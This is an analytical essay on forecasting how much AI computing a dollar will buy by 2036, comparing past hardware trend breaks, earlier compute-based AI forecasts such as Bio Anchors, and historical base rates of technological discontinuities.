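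The 2007 roadmap's lower forecast was still too high. Intel's Core i7-4790K of 2014 ran at 4.0 GHz, or 4.4 GHz in short bursts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. For that year, the 2005 roadmap had forecast 28 GHz, seven times the chip's normal speed, and the 2007 roadmap had forecast 7.9 GHz, about twice. The comparison is slightly unfair because the roadmaps gave the speed of the fastest local circuits and served partly as targets for the industry, but neither fact explains a sevenfold error.

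The 2005 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) forecast transistor counts accurately. It forecast 1.55 billion for a mainstream processor in 2014, and that year's Core i7-4790K had about 1.4 billion. For the largest chip that factories could print in 2020, it forecast 62 billion. Nvidia's A100, a 1.4 GHz AI chip of almost that size, went on sale in 2020 with 54 billion, so the 15-year forecast was about 14% too high.

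A forecaster could have found the problem by extending a second trend. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* describes a chart that Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed in 1999. It compared the heat per unit area of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. If clock speeds kept rising, so would the heat, and nobody had an affordable way to remove it. A forecaster extending AI price-performance today should ask what else would have to keep growing, such as the supply of fast memory.

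For decades, clock speed was a good stand-in for price-performance, but it stopped being one within a couple of years. Clock speeds stalled, while the cost of computing kept falling because chipmakers used the extra transistors to build more processors on each chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, included new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the decline in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reviews a series in which the instructions per second that a dollar buys grew tenfold about every four years from 2000 to 2014. That was slightly faster than the average since 1940, although the data seem to weaken in the last few years.

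The extra processors helped a lot with programs that can do many calculations at once, such as neural network training, but little with programs that have to do their steps in order.

### The move to graphics processors

In 2010 most AI researchers still trained neural networks on CPUs. A forecaster could have extended at least two trends, the compute used in training and the price of that compute. One of these forecasts would have been too high and the other too low.

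*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from 2010 to 2020 would have predicted 64-fold growth. At the later rate, compute grew about a million-fold, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 16,000. This is by far the largest error in any of these episodes, but better hardware caused only part of it. According to Epoch AI's older study, the price-performance of GPUs grew about 17-fold per decade. Even if switching from ordinary processors to GPUs was worth another factor of ten, hardware would explain only 170-fold growth. The remaining factor of about 6,000 came from larger budgets, longer training and better use of the chips.

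Meanwhile, the price of compute fell more slowly than the trend implied. AI Impacts estimates that computing per dollar had been rising tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century. From 2011 to 2017, while GPUs were transforming AI, computing per dollar on the cheapest hardware rose at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A forecaster extrapolating the earlier trend in 2011 would have expected a gain of 32 times by 2017. The actual gain was between 2.4 and 4 times, so the forecast would have been 8 to 13 times too high.

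These results are compatible because the GPU shift consisted of researchers switching to hardware that already existed. Sales to gamers had funded the development of GPUs, and their price-performance had been improving steadily since at least 2006. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported that a GPU could train certain neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. Three years later AlexNet, trained on two gaming GPUs, won an image-recognition contest and persuaded many researchers to switch. A careful forecaster in 2010 could therefore have predicted the gain, though not by extrapolating the trend for ordinary processors.

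Two experiments show how large the gain could be. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. After three days, one of its artificial neurons responded strongly to human faces, although nobody had labelled any faces in the training images. In *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* (2013), Coates and colleagues trained a similar network of about the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each.

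The drop from 1,000 machines to three is more than 300-fold, which overstates what the chips contributed. A machine with four GPUs costs more than an ordinary server. If it cost three times as much, the total cost would fall about 100-fold, equal to nearly 14 years of progress at 1.4 times a year. Some of that saving came from faster communication between machines. Le and colleagues coordinated a thousand machines over an ordinary network, while Coates and colleagues linked a few machines with very fast connections and wrote software designed for them. The experiments therefore measure the gain from the whole system and can't isolate the price-performance of a GPU.

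Such gains come most easily to tasks with enough demand to justify designing hardware for them. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes this as a split between a fast lane and a slow lane. Bitcoin mining is in the fast lane because it repeats one fixed calculation, and chips built only for that calculation are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose chips. Tasks with little demand or very varied calculations stay in the slow lane, on general-purpose chips. AI had clearly entered the fast lane by the late 2010s, when chipmakers began to redesign their products for it.

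### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation, so the chip spends less time and energy handling instructions and moving data. Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, the P100, could do 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its successor, the V100, could do 125 trillion with tensor cores, about six times as many. A forecaster using the working trend would have expected a 1.4-fold gain in that year. A sixfold gain would have taken more than five years at that rate, so the V100 arrived about four years early, before allowing for its higher price.

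Other measures of the same chips stayed close to the trend. The V100 was 1.5 times as fast as the P100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and moved data to and from memory only 1.2 times as fast. Whether 2017 counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on which specification the forecaster followed. Developers gained less than the headline figure suggests, because many parts of a training run wait for data from memory.

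Later chips combined tensor cores with shorter numbers. A discussion under the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) gives figures for one gaming GPU, the RTX 4090. The chip does 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second. Tensor cores raise this to 330 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed to 661 trillion, and skipping zeros in networks pruned to a fixed pattern doubles it again, to 1,321 trillion. The chip's highest advertised speed is therefore 16 times its general-purpose speed.

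Tensor cores, like shorter number formats, give a one-time gain, because designers can move a network's arithmetic to them only once. A 16-fold gain spread over ten years adds 32% a year to a trend based on advertised speeds.

Correcting for the length of numbers removes only some of this. The previous section's comparison of the P100 and the GB300, which showed a 37-fold gain in nine years, makes that correction but still includes the introduction of tensor cores. The sixfold gain in 2017 was about four times the gain expected from the trend. Removing that factor of four lowers the growth rate from 1.49 to about 1.28 times a year. This is a rough calculation from a handful of chips, and one could reasonably object that every trend in hardware consists of gains that engineers can make only once, and that so far they have always found another. We don't know whether they will find one as large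 as tensor cores by 2036. Still, the calculation suggests that 1.49 is too high for a central forecast, and that a forecast of 1.4 already assumes some further inventions.

### The argument from Kurzweil's curve

Some forecasters think even 1.49 is far too low. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900, covering hardware from mechanical devices to integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's curve bends upwards, which means the growth rate keeps rising. This is called super-exponential growth.

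*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends the chart to 2023 and argues that the century-long curve is a better guide than a trend measured over ten or fifteen years, even if nobody can name the next hardware paradigm. In its account, each paradigm starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The shorter trend covers only one paradigm, so it misses the gain from moving to the next, while the century-long curve includes all the past moves. The post forecast that price-performance would improve by roughly 1,000 times by 2030 on this curve, compared with 10 times on an ordinary exponential.

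The curve fits loosely. Its author drew it by eye and warned that the numbers were rough. At the time, the curve implied a doubling every 0.93 years. At a constant rate, that gives about a 180-fold increase over seven years, so the figure of 1,000 also depends on how quickly the growth rate rises.

Three years of data now allow a partial test. By Epoch AI's measure, price-performance rose 2.5-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The ordinary exponential, which rises 10-fold in seven years, implies the same 2.5-fold gain over that period. The super-exponential curve implies a nearly 8-fold gain, even without any further acceleration. If Epoch AI's fitted rate of 49% a year continued for seven years, price-performance would rise 16-fold, or between 9-fold and 35-fold across the rate's 90% confidence interval. The super-exponential forecast is almost 30 times the top of that range.

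The test is imperfect because the two measures differ in several ways:

- **Which chips count.** The post uses the best value it can find, a $270 gaming card from AMD. Epoch AI averages over everything that buyers of AI chips spent.
- **What the price includes.** The gaming card sells in a competitive market at its list price. Most of the money in Epoch AI's data goes to Nvidia, which earns high margins.
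- **What counts as performance.** The post's chart uses 32-bit speed for its latest point, while Epoch AI corrects for the length of the numbers.

Mixing the measures can create or hide a breakthrough. In Epoch AI's units, the AMD card of 2023 delivered about four times as much computing power per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the start of that year, and more than the average at the end of 2025. But it has little memory and no fast links to other chips, so developers could not simply have bought thousands of them to train a large model. The post's table also compares different kinds of arithmetic. It shows Nvidia's H100 as 1.6 times better value than the AMD card, using the H100's highest 8-bit speed and the AMD card's 32-bit speed. With 32-bit arithmetic on both chips, the AMD card is 36 times better value.

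The differences would reconcile the data with the super-exponential forecast only if the best-value hardware were improving much faster than the average. The evidence on cheap hardware suggests otherwise. A former chip designer replied to the post with a list of the cheapest systems of each period. In that list, a 100-fold gain in performance per dollar took 6 years from 1997, the next took 9 years, and the one after that took 11. On a super-exponential curve, those intervals should have become shorter. The list comes from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts considers an earlier version of it dubious, but it ends with the same AMD card that the post uses to show that the curve still holds.

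In the discussion, the post's author defended the forecast by arguing that chips could become much cheaper even if they did not become much faster. Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much cheaper. In the year to January 2024, the company had revenue of $61 billion and operating income of $33 billion. If it had sold the same chips at no profit, they would have cost a little less than half as much. Buyers would have got about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar, equal to just over two years of progress, but this gain could happen only once.

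The post also claims that at any time in the past century, someone using an exponential trend to forecast a decade ahead would have been too low, by a growing margin. This is true for a forecaster who fits a single exponential to all the data since 1900, because the slow decades before 1945 pull down the average growth rate. But by Nordhaus's figures, four of the six forecasts made by extending only the latest decade's trend were too high. Much of the upward bend in the curve comes from the arrival of electronic computers in the 1940s and the acceleration after 1985, and the rest of the record gives little support to a continuously rising growth rate.

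A long trend already includes paradigm changes, which is a reason not to add a separate allowance for them. Nordhaus found that average growth from 1945 to 2006, a period that includes vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, was equivalent to a factor of about 1.57 a year, or about 90 over ten years. The interval for 2036 runs from a factor of 3 to 290, so it already covers a decade of growth at that average rate. A trend based only on GPUs includes fewer hardware changes, so a forecaster who uses one has more reason to allow for new paradigms separately.

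### What stayed on trend and what broke

| Quantity and period | Gain or level forecast from the trend | Outcome | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, calculators to electronics, 1945–55 | 1.06 times | 91 times | 86 times too low |
| Computing per dollar, vacuum tubes to transistors, 1955–65 | 91 times | 70 times | 1.3 times too high |
| Transistors on a mainstream processor, 2014 | 1.55 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.1 times too high |
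| Clock speed, 2014 | 28 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 7 times too high |
| Training compute, 2010–20 | 64 times | about 1 million times | 16,000 times too low |
| Cheapest computing per dollar, 2011–17 | 32 times | 2.4 to 4 times | 8 to 13 times too high |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip, 2016–17 | 1.4 times | 6 times | 4 times too low |
| AI computing per dollar, 2023–25, ordinary exponential | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | none |

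The number of transistors on a chip was the most dependable of these quantities. Clock speed depended on a single method of improvement, and its trend broke as soon as that method stopped working. Computing per dollar falls between the two. Engineers can raise it in many ways, so it kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, but its growth rate has varied between decades since 1945, from 1.24 to 2.1 times a year. The trend in training compute broke most sharply because training compute also depends on how much people choose to spend, which is one reason to forecast computing per dollar separately.

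These episodes support a central forecast that a dollar will buy about 29 times as much AI computing in 2036 as in 2026. They also suggest how large a surprise could be. An error like that of 1955, when the hardware changed completely, would be small compared with the existing interval. An error like that of 1985 would raise the figure to about 5,500 times.

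## Learning from earlier compute-based forecasts of AI

Since 2020, several forecasters have extended compute trends to estimate when AI will reach some level of capability. Each had to make assumptions about hardware prices, and enough time has passed to compare some of those assumptions with actual prices.

The most influential of these forecasts is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when developers could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method. Cotra first guessed how much compute such a system would need, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected how much effective compute developers could buy, based on trends in hardware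 prices, spending and algorithms. The forecast date is the year when the compute developers can buy reaches the amount needed. Her best guess was a 46% chance that developers could afford enough compute by 2050.

### What Cotra assumed about hardware

Bio Anchors measures hardware in FLOP per dollar, the total number of operations that a dollar of computing time buys. This differs from price-performance because it also depends on rental prices and on how much of a chip's peak speed developers use. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, so FLOP per dollar would grow 1.32 times a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the period since the early 2010s. She capped FLOP per dollar at 10²⁴, but at her assumed rate hardware would not reach the cap until the 2070s.

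Cotra considered new hardware paradigms when she chose her halving time, so it already includes some allowance for them, and adding a separate one would partly double count them. Hadshar (2023) collects her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Progress between 2008 and 2018 had been slower than before, and Cotra thought this probably reflected diminishing returns in silicon manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of paradigm, so she did not want to extend one slow decade over a period several times as long.

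The cap reflects the improvements she could foresee in silicon. She kept it in the model, although she wrote that she would bet on hardware eventually passing it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. She thought optical computing was the nearest candidate, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing (which saves energy by not erasing information) and quantum computing further off. Keeping the cap makes no difference to a forecast to 2036, and she considered her price forecast most solid up to about 2040.

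The growth rate has held up better than the starting level. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost a tenfold increase, for three reasons:

- Her reference chip had been Nvidia's V100. The A100, which came out just after her report, was two to three times as powerful per dollar.
- She had used public rental prices, but large companies pay two to three times less.
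- She had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's peak speed, and they had since reached about half.

That revision equals eight years of progress at her own rate. Only the first reason involves better hardware, and it amounts to one new generation of chips. A forecaster who saw the two estimates without the explanation could easily have mistaken the difference for a breakthrough.

### Davidson's version

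In 2023 Tom Davidson published a more elaborate model in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Its central question was how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Open Philanthropy calls the model semi-endogenous in its abstract, a term from economics for models in which research effort drives technical progress and each gain takes more effort than the last.

Hardware works the same way in the model. Price-performance improves as more money, people and compute go into hardware research, and a new design takes a year to enter production. A new paradigm is just one result of research effort, and AI can supply some of that effort. When John Crox updated the model with recent data in 2025, hardware efficiency in the central scenario rose about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, the same increase would take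 27 years.

Unlike optical computing, this wildcard requires no particular invention, only that AI systems take over hardware research and that research is what limits progress. The second condition is doubtful over so short a period, because chipmakers also need factories and machines, and a one-year lag between design and production leaves little time to build them. Still, a forecaster who expects AI to automate research before 2036 has a reason, not found in the history of computing prices, to widen the upper tail.

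### Where the large error came from

Crox's update doubles as a report card. It compares the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements from 2020 to 2025, and most of the comparison applies to Bio Anchors too. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on both hardware prices and spending. They were far too low on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when they had assumed 30%. Effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 times they expected. (The 3.6 may even flatter Davidson, whose interactive model started at about 2.5.)

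On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. If algorithms supplied a factor of 1.3 out of a total of 3.6, all the other inputs together had to supply 2.8. The measured factors were 3.0 for algorithms and 3.6 for raw compute alone, which happens to match the earlier total. Most of the rest of the shortfall probably comes from longer training runs, which both models left out.

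Over five years, the difference between growing 10.7 times a year and 3.6 times a year compounds to a factor of about 230. For hardware prices alone to cause an error that large, price-performance would have had to get 16 years ahead of a trend of growing 1.4 times a year. No hardware advance since 2020 has come close to that.

Cotra's algorithmic estimate started from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three and a half years, because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined task to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research suggested adjusting in the opposite direction, because measured progress is slower on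 easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

A forecaster in 2020 could have corrected most of the error in their forecast by spending an extra month on algorithms, whereas spending that month on the odds of optical computing would not have made the forecast any more accurate as of 2025.

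Correcting the growth rates explains only part of the change in forecast dates. Crox's new rates moved the date of full automation in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, he also had to lower the estimate of how much compute full automation requires, arguing that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks.

### Yudkowsky's missing paradigm

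The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that some new way of building AI would make the calculation irrelevant before its forecast date arrived. He expected a change too large for the model to represent as faster algorithmic progress. The case for hardware wildcards has the same form: thirty years is a long time, many people are looking for something better, and a trend line leaves out whatever they find.

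*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that no such shift has happened. Compute and scaling laws have continued to describe progress well. The one candidate since 2020 is the arrival around 2024 of models that compute for longer before they answer, which visibly bent the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The essay describes this as interesting but too small to count, and notes that Cotra's model did not track task length.

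Yudkowsky could fairly reply that important changes tend to occur in quantities the model does not track. The new models moved much of their computation from training to use, which changes the hardware developers want but did not invalidate the compute trend. His broader conclusion has held up better than the mechanism he proposed. He argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find new ones. So far, support for his conclusion has come from the first possibility. The same reasoning is weaker for hardware, because price-performance can also fall below its trend.

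### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Bio Anchors, for all its detail, rested mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount they need, even enough to simulate evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that this is one background assumption among many, and that AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law ends.

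How well the objection holds depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending would double every 2.5 years, the same rate as price-performance, while algorithms improved by roughly 30% a year. On these assumptions, cheaper hardware supplies about a third of the growth in effective compute. Its share rises later because she limited spending on a single training run to 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows only 3% a year in her model. A forecast of AI in the 2050s or later therefore did depend heavily on decades of cheaper chips.

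Between 2020 and 2025, however, falling hardware prices accounted for only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute, assuming the working trend of 1.4 times a year. If prices had stopped falling in 2020, effective compute would still have grown more than sevenfold a year. Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two uncertain numbers, but the number that mattered here was the rate of algorithmic progress. He mentioned it almost in passing, pointing out that Cotra's estimate came from one paper on image classifiers.

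### Hobbhahn's distributions, and a tournament that used them

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident. It used single values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency, whereas he would have used distributions that change over time. The outcome supports him. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, a year that is now near the middle of the range forecasters discuss. A distribution for algorithmic progress wide enough to include Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate would have allowed for 13 times as much improvement over ten years as her central figure did.

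But distributions only help if they are wide enough and start in the right place, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this contest from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave a median and a range for each quantity.

For one question, forecasters estimated the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converts the answers to Cotra's units, FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. They expected the price to halve every 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050, which implies about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ in 2050 and, if the decline is steady, about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ in 2030.

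The 2024 forecast was already far too low in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for that year was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median forecast and nearly three times the top of the range. It was also more than twice the level on that steady path for 2030. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since the question asked for retail prices and left out gains specific to machine learning. The rest comes from mistakes by the forecasters. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying.

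Hadshar traces most of the long-run disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters to the chance that technologies such as optical computing will cut prices. Prices fall 16-fold in ten years under Cotra's halving time and 5-fold under the superforecasters', so the two forecasts differ by a factor of three by 2036 and a factor of 15 over 25 years. However, the superforecasters' halving time depends on their faulty starting price, so it is poor evidence about new hardware. They also wrote about many ways prices could stay high, including a war over Taiwan, physical limits and a shift of engineering effort from calculating speed to memory.

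The tournament's forecasters did no better on spending. Hadshar (2023) points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, although GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million in 2022. Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms into a model by Epoch AI, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065. The hardware price inputs stayed the same, so the entire 29-year delay came from the spending and algorithm forecasts.

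By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group's median did not clearly beat it. Forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated technologies that had yet to prove themselves commercially. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. This is a reason for caution about adjusting a price forecast because a new kind of chip looks promising. The results are weaker evidence about rare breakthroughs, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that ignores such events will nearly always score well over two or three years.

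### Ruling out a successor to silicon

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the firmest position on new hardware. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, listed ten things that would have to happen first, and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.4%. One of the ten was that the cost of running an AI equivalent to a human worker would fall below $25 an hour. They gave this a 16% chance, partly because they saw no real successor to the transistor. They expected hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, mainly through better chip design.

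Sanders had studied the alternatives, including optical, quantum, magnetic and reversible computing, during a doctorate in applied physics, so the judgement deserves some weight. Although the two forecasters ruled out any replacement for silicon, they still allowed for a hundredfold gain in 15 years, or 1.36 times a year. That is only slightly below the working trend and above the rate in Bio Anchors, which gives a 64-fold gain over the same period.

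Hardware doesn't explain most of their scepticism either. If a breakthrough made the $25 step certain, their overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. If it also guaranteed that manufacturers could build enough chips and power plants, which they give a 46% chance, the probability would reach about 5%. Their remaining doubts are about algorithms, robots, regulation and war.

Here is what each of these assumptions implies over ten years. They don't all measure quite the same thing, so only the growth rates are comparable.

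| Forecast | Growth a year | Gain over ten years | Treatment of new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.32 times | 16 times | Partly included in the trend |
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 1.18 times | 5 times | Possible, with less weight than Cotra gave it |
| Superforecasters' 90% range | 1.10 to 1.31 times | 2.5 to 14 times | As above |
| Upper limit from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1.36 times | 22 times | No successor to transistors |
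| Working trend | 1.4 times | 29 times | Includes past changes of chip design |

The central figures range from 5 to 29 times, within the interval of 3 to 290 times that ordinary forecast errors already justify. Opinions about new paradigms changed these forecasts surprisingly little, and none of the forecasts came close to Kurzweil's curve.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

More recent forecasts examine chip supply more closely. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the world would have 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing capacity by 2030, measured by the electricity it uses. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about Europe's position in AI, starts from that estimate and lowers it, projecting growth from roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It reports that the AI Futures Project's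 forthcoming forecast is also slower than its first.

The main reason is a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes. Europe 2031 projects about 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031, so 370 GW is just achievable. Annual growth in AI capacity falls from a historical 3.4 times to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. This account of the two forecasts includes no new hardware paradigm.

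Because the forecast is in units of electrical power, a chip that did ten times as many calculations per watt would leave the 370 GW unchanged. The same problem already affects comparisons between countries. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing capacity measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in computing power, because its chips are less efficient. Estimating how much computing those gigawatts will deliver requires a separate forecast of efficiency, which would include any allowance for new hardware.

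It is easy to defend leaving a replacement for silicon out of a five-year forecast. Manufacturers would have to turn a laboratory device into a product, build factories for it and persuade developers to rewrite their software, all while silicon kept improving. IBM worked on its superconducting computer for well over a decade and never sold one. But even a five-year forecast of computing performance should leave room for a surprise like tensor cores, which were a new design made in existing factories.

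The omission is harder to justify for 2036. Cotra trusted her price trend for about twenty years, of which only six have passed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw no successor to the transistor within a similar period, of which only three have passed. A new device probably still can't displace silicon across the whole market in ten years, so it is reasonable to assume in a central forecast that none will. But one could take over a specialised part of AI computing in that time, if that part is large enough to pay for the factories.

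## Estimating how often off-trend breakthroughs occur

Researchers have made two serious attempts to estimate a base rate for breakthroughs by measuring how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Both put the rate at about 0.1% a year for the largest jumps. But that rate is easy to misapply to AI chips, which improve much faster than most of the technologies the figure is based on.

A breakthrough counts here if, within two or three years, new hardware lets the average dollar spent on AI chips buy ten times as much computation as expected from the trend. A laboratory device that nobody can buy doesn't count, and neither does a chip that is ten times better at one narrow task.

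### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a discontinuity in years. The researchers divided the gain over the previous record by the average annual rate of progress up to that record, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 units five years later. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

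On an exponential trend where a technology improves by a factor of g each year, a sudden improvement by a factor of J equals ln J / ln g years of progress.

The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. Without this filter, sparse or erratic records would seem full of breakthroughs, because the next data point will miss almost any line we draw through them.

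### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, such as the length of bridges, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, of which only 20 were robust. Ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. None of them is in computing. The investigation also included chess programs and AlexNet's image recognition result, but neither showed a jump of more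 than ten years' progress.

On average, each trend had large, robust jumps at a rate of 0.1% a year, or one in a thousand years. When the researchers pooled the years of all the trends, the rate fell to about 0.02% a year, largely because some trends include thousands of years of poor early data.

The 38 trends are not a fair sample of technology, because AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped. Some came from a bounty it had offered, and others from searching for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its rate of jumps as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

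The choice of measure affects the rate too. Sixteen of the trends follow one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years. Six follow something closer to what users wanted, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. These averaged 0.3 jumps, none of them large.

One likely reason is that a builder can push a single feature to an extreme by sacrificing everything else. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released more than 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper. Price-performance includes cost, so it should jump less often than a specification such as peak speed, though six trends are too few to estimate the difference.

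Some of the jumps were predictable. Early aeroplanes improved gradually, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace argues that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could similarly have foreseen the jump caused by missiles. New computing hardware might also improve for years in a niche and affect average price-performance only once it can run whole AI models. A forecaster who follows such hardware can raise the probability of a jump as the hardware approaches that threshold.

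### Superconductors and optical fibre

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. In 1986 physicists found a material that worked at 35 K, and in 1987 another that worked at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the second discovery as a 140-year jump, because the 58 K gain took one year and would have taken about 141 years at the old rate.

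The temperature had risen by a factor of only 2.7. An overnight rise of the same size in the price-performance of AI chips would equal less than three years of progress at the working trend.

AI Impacts found that superconductors improved much faster after the jump, by 5.7 K a year. But this pace did not last for materials that work at ordinary pressure. Their record then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. In March 2026 Sabine's Newsletter reported that researchers in Texas had raised it from 133 K, set in 1993, to 151 K. That is an average gain of 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. This case suggests that a breakthrough in AI hardware might not bring permanently faster growth.

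Optical fibre, by contrast, was a new technology that transformed an industry without a clear jump in performance. Engineers measure a communication line by multiplying its data rate by the distance it can carry data. On this measure, fibre arrived 27 years earlier than an ordinary exponential trend would predict. However, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) concludes that there was probably no jump of even ten years, because a curve whose growth rate keeps rising fits the data better.

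The 27-year figure also depends on data that omit improved versions of copper cable and early, inferior versions of fibre. AI Impacts thinks fibre was probably no more than twice as good as the best copper cable when it appeared, which amounts to about six years of progress at the rate of the time. AI Impacts has not corrected some known errors in the analysis, but doesn't expect them to change the conclusion.

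### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a sample of technologies that hadn't been selected for having discontinuities, so he took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. He read about each and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big discontinuity, including aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and the transistor.

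To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. He started the clock no earlier than 1750 and left out printing, which jumped in 1450. The average wait was 88 years, which he converted to a chance of about 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point. Sempere assumed that a third of his 12 cases would pass the stricter test for a large, robust jump, which leaves 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%. The rate for a technology picked at random is therefore 10% of 1%, or 0.1% a year.

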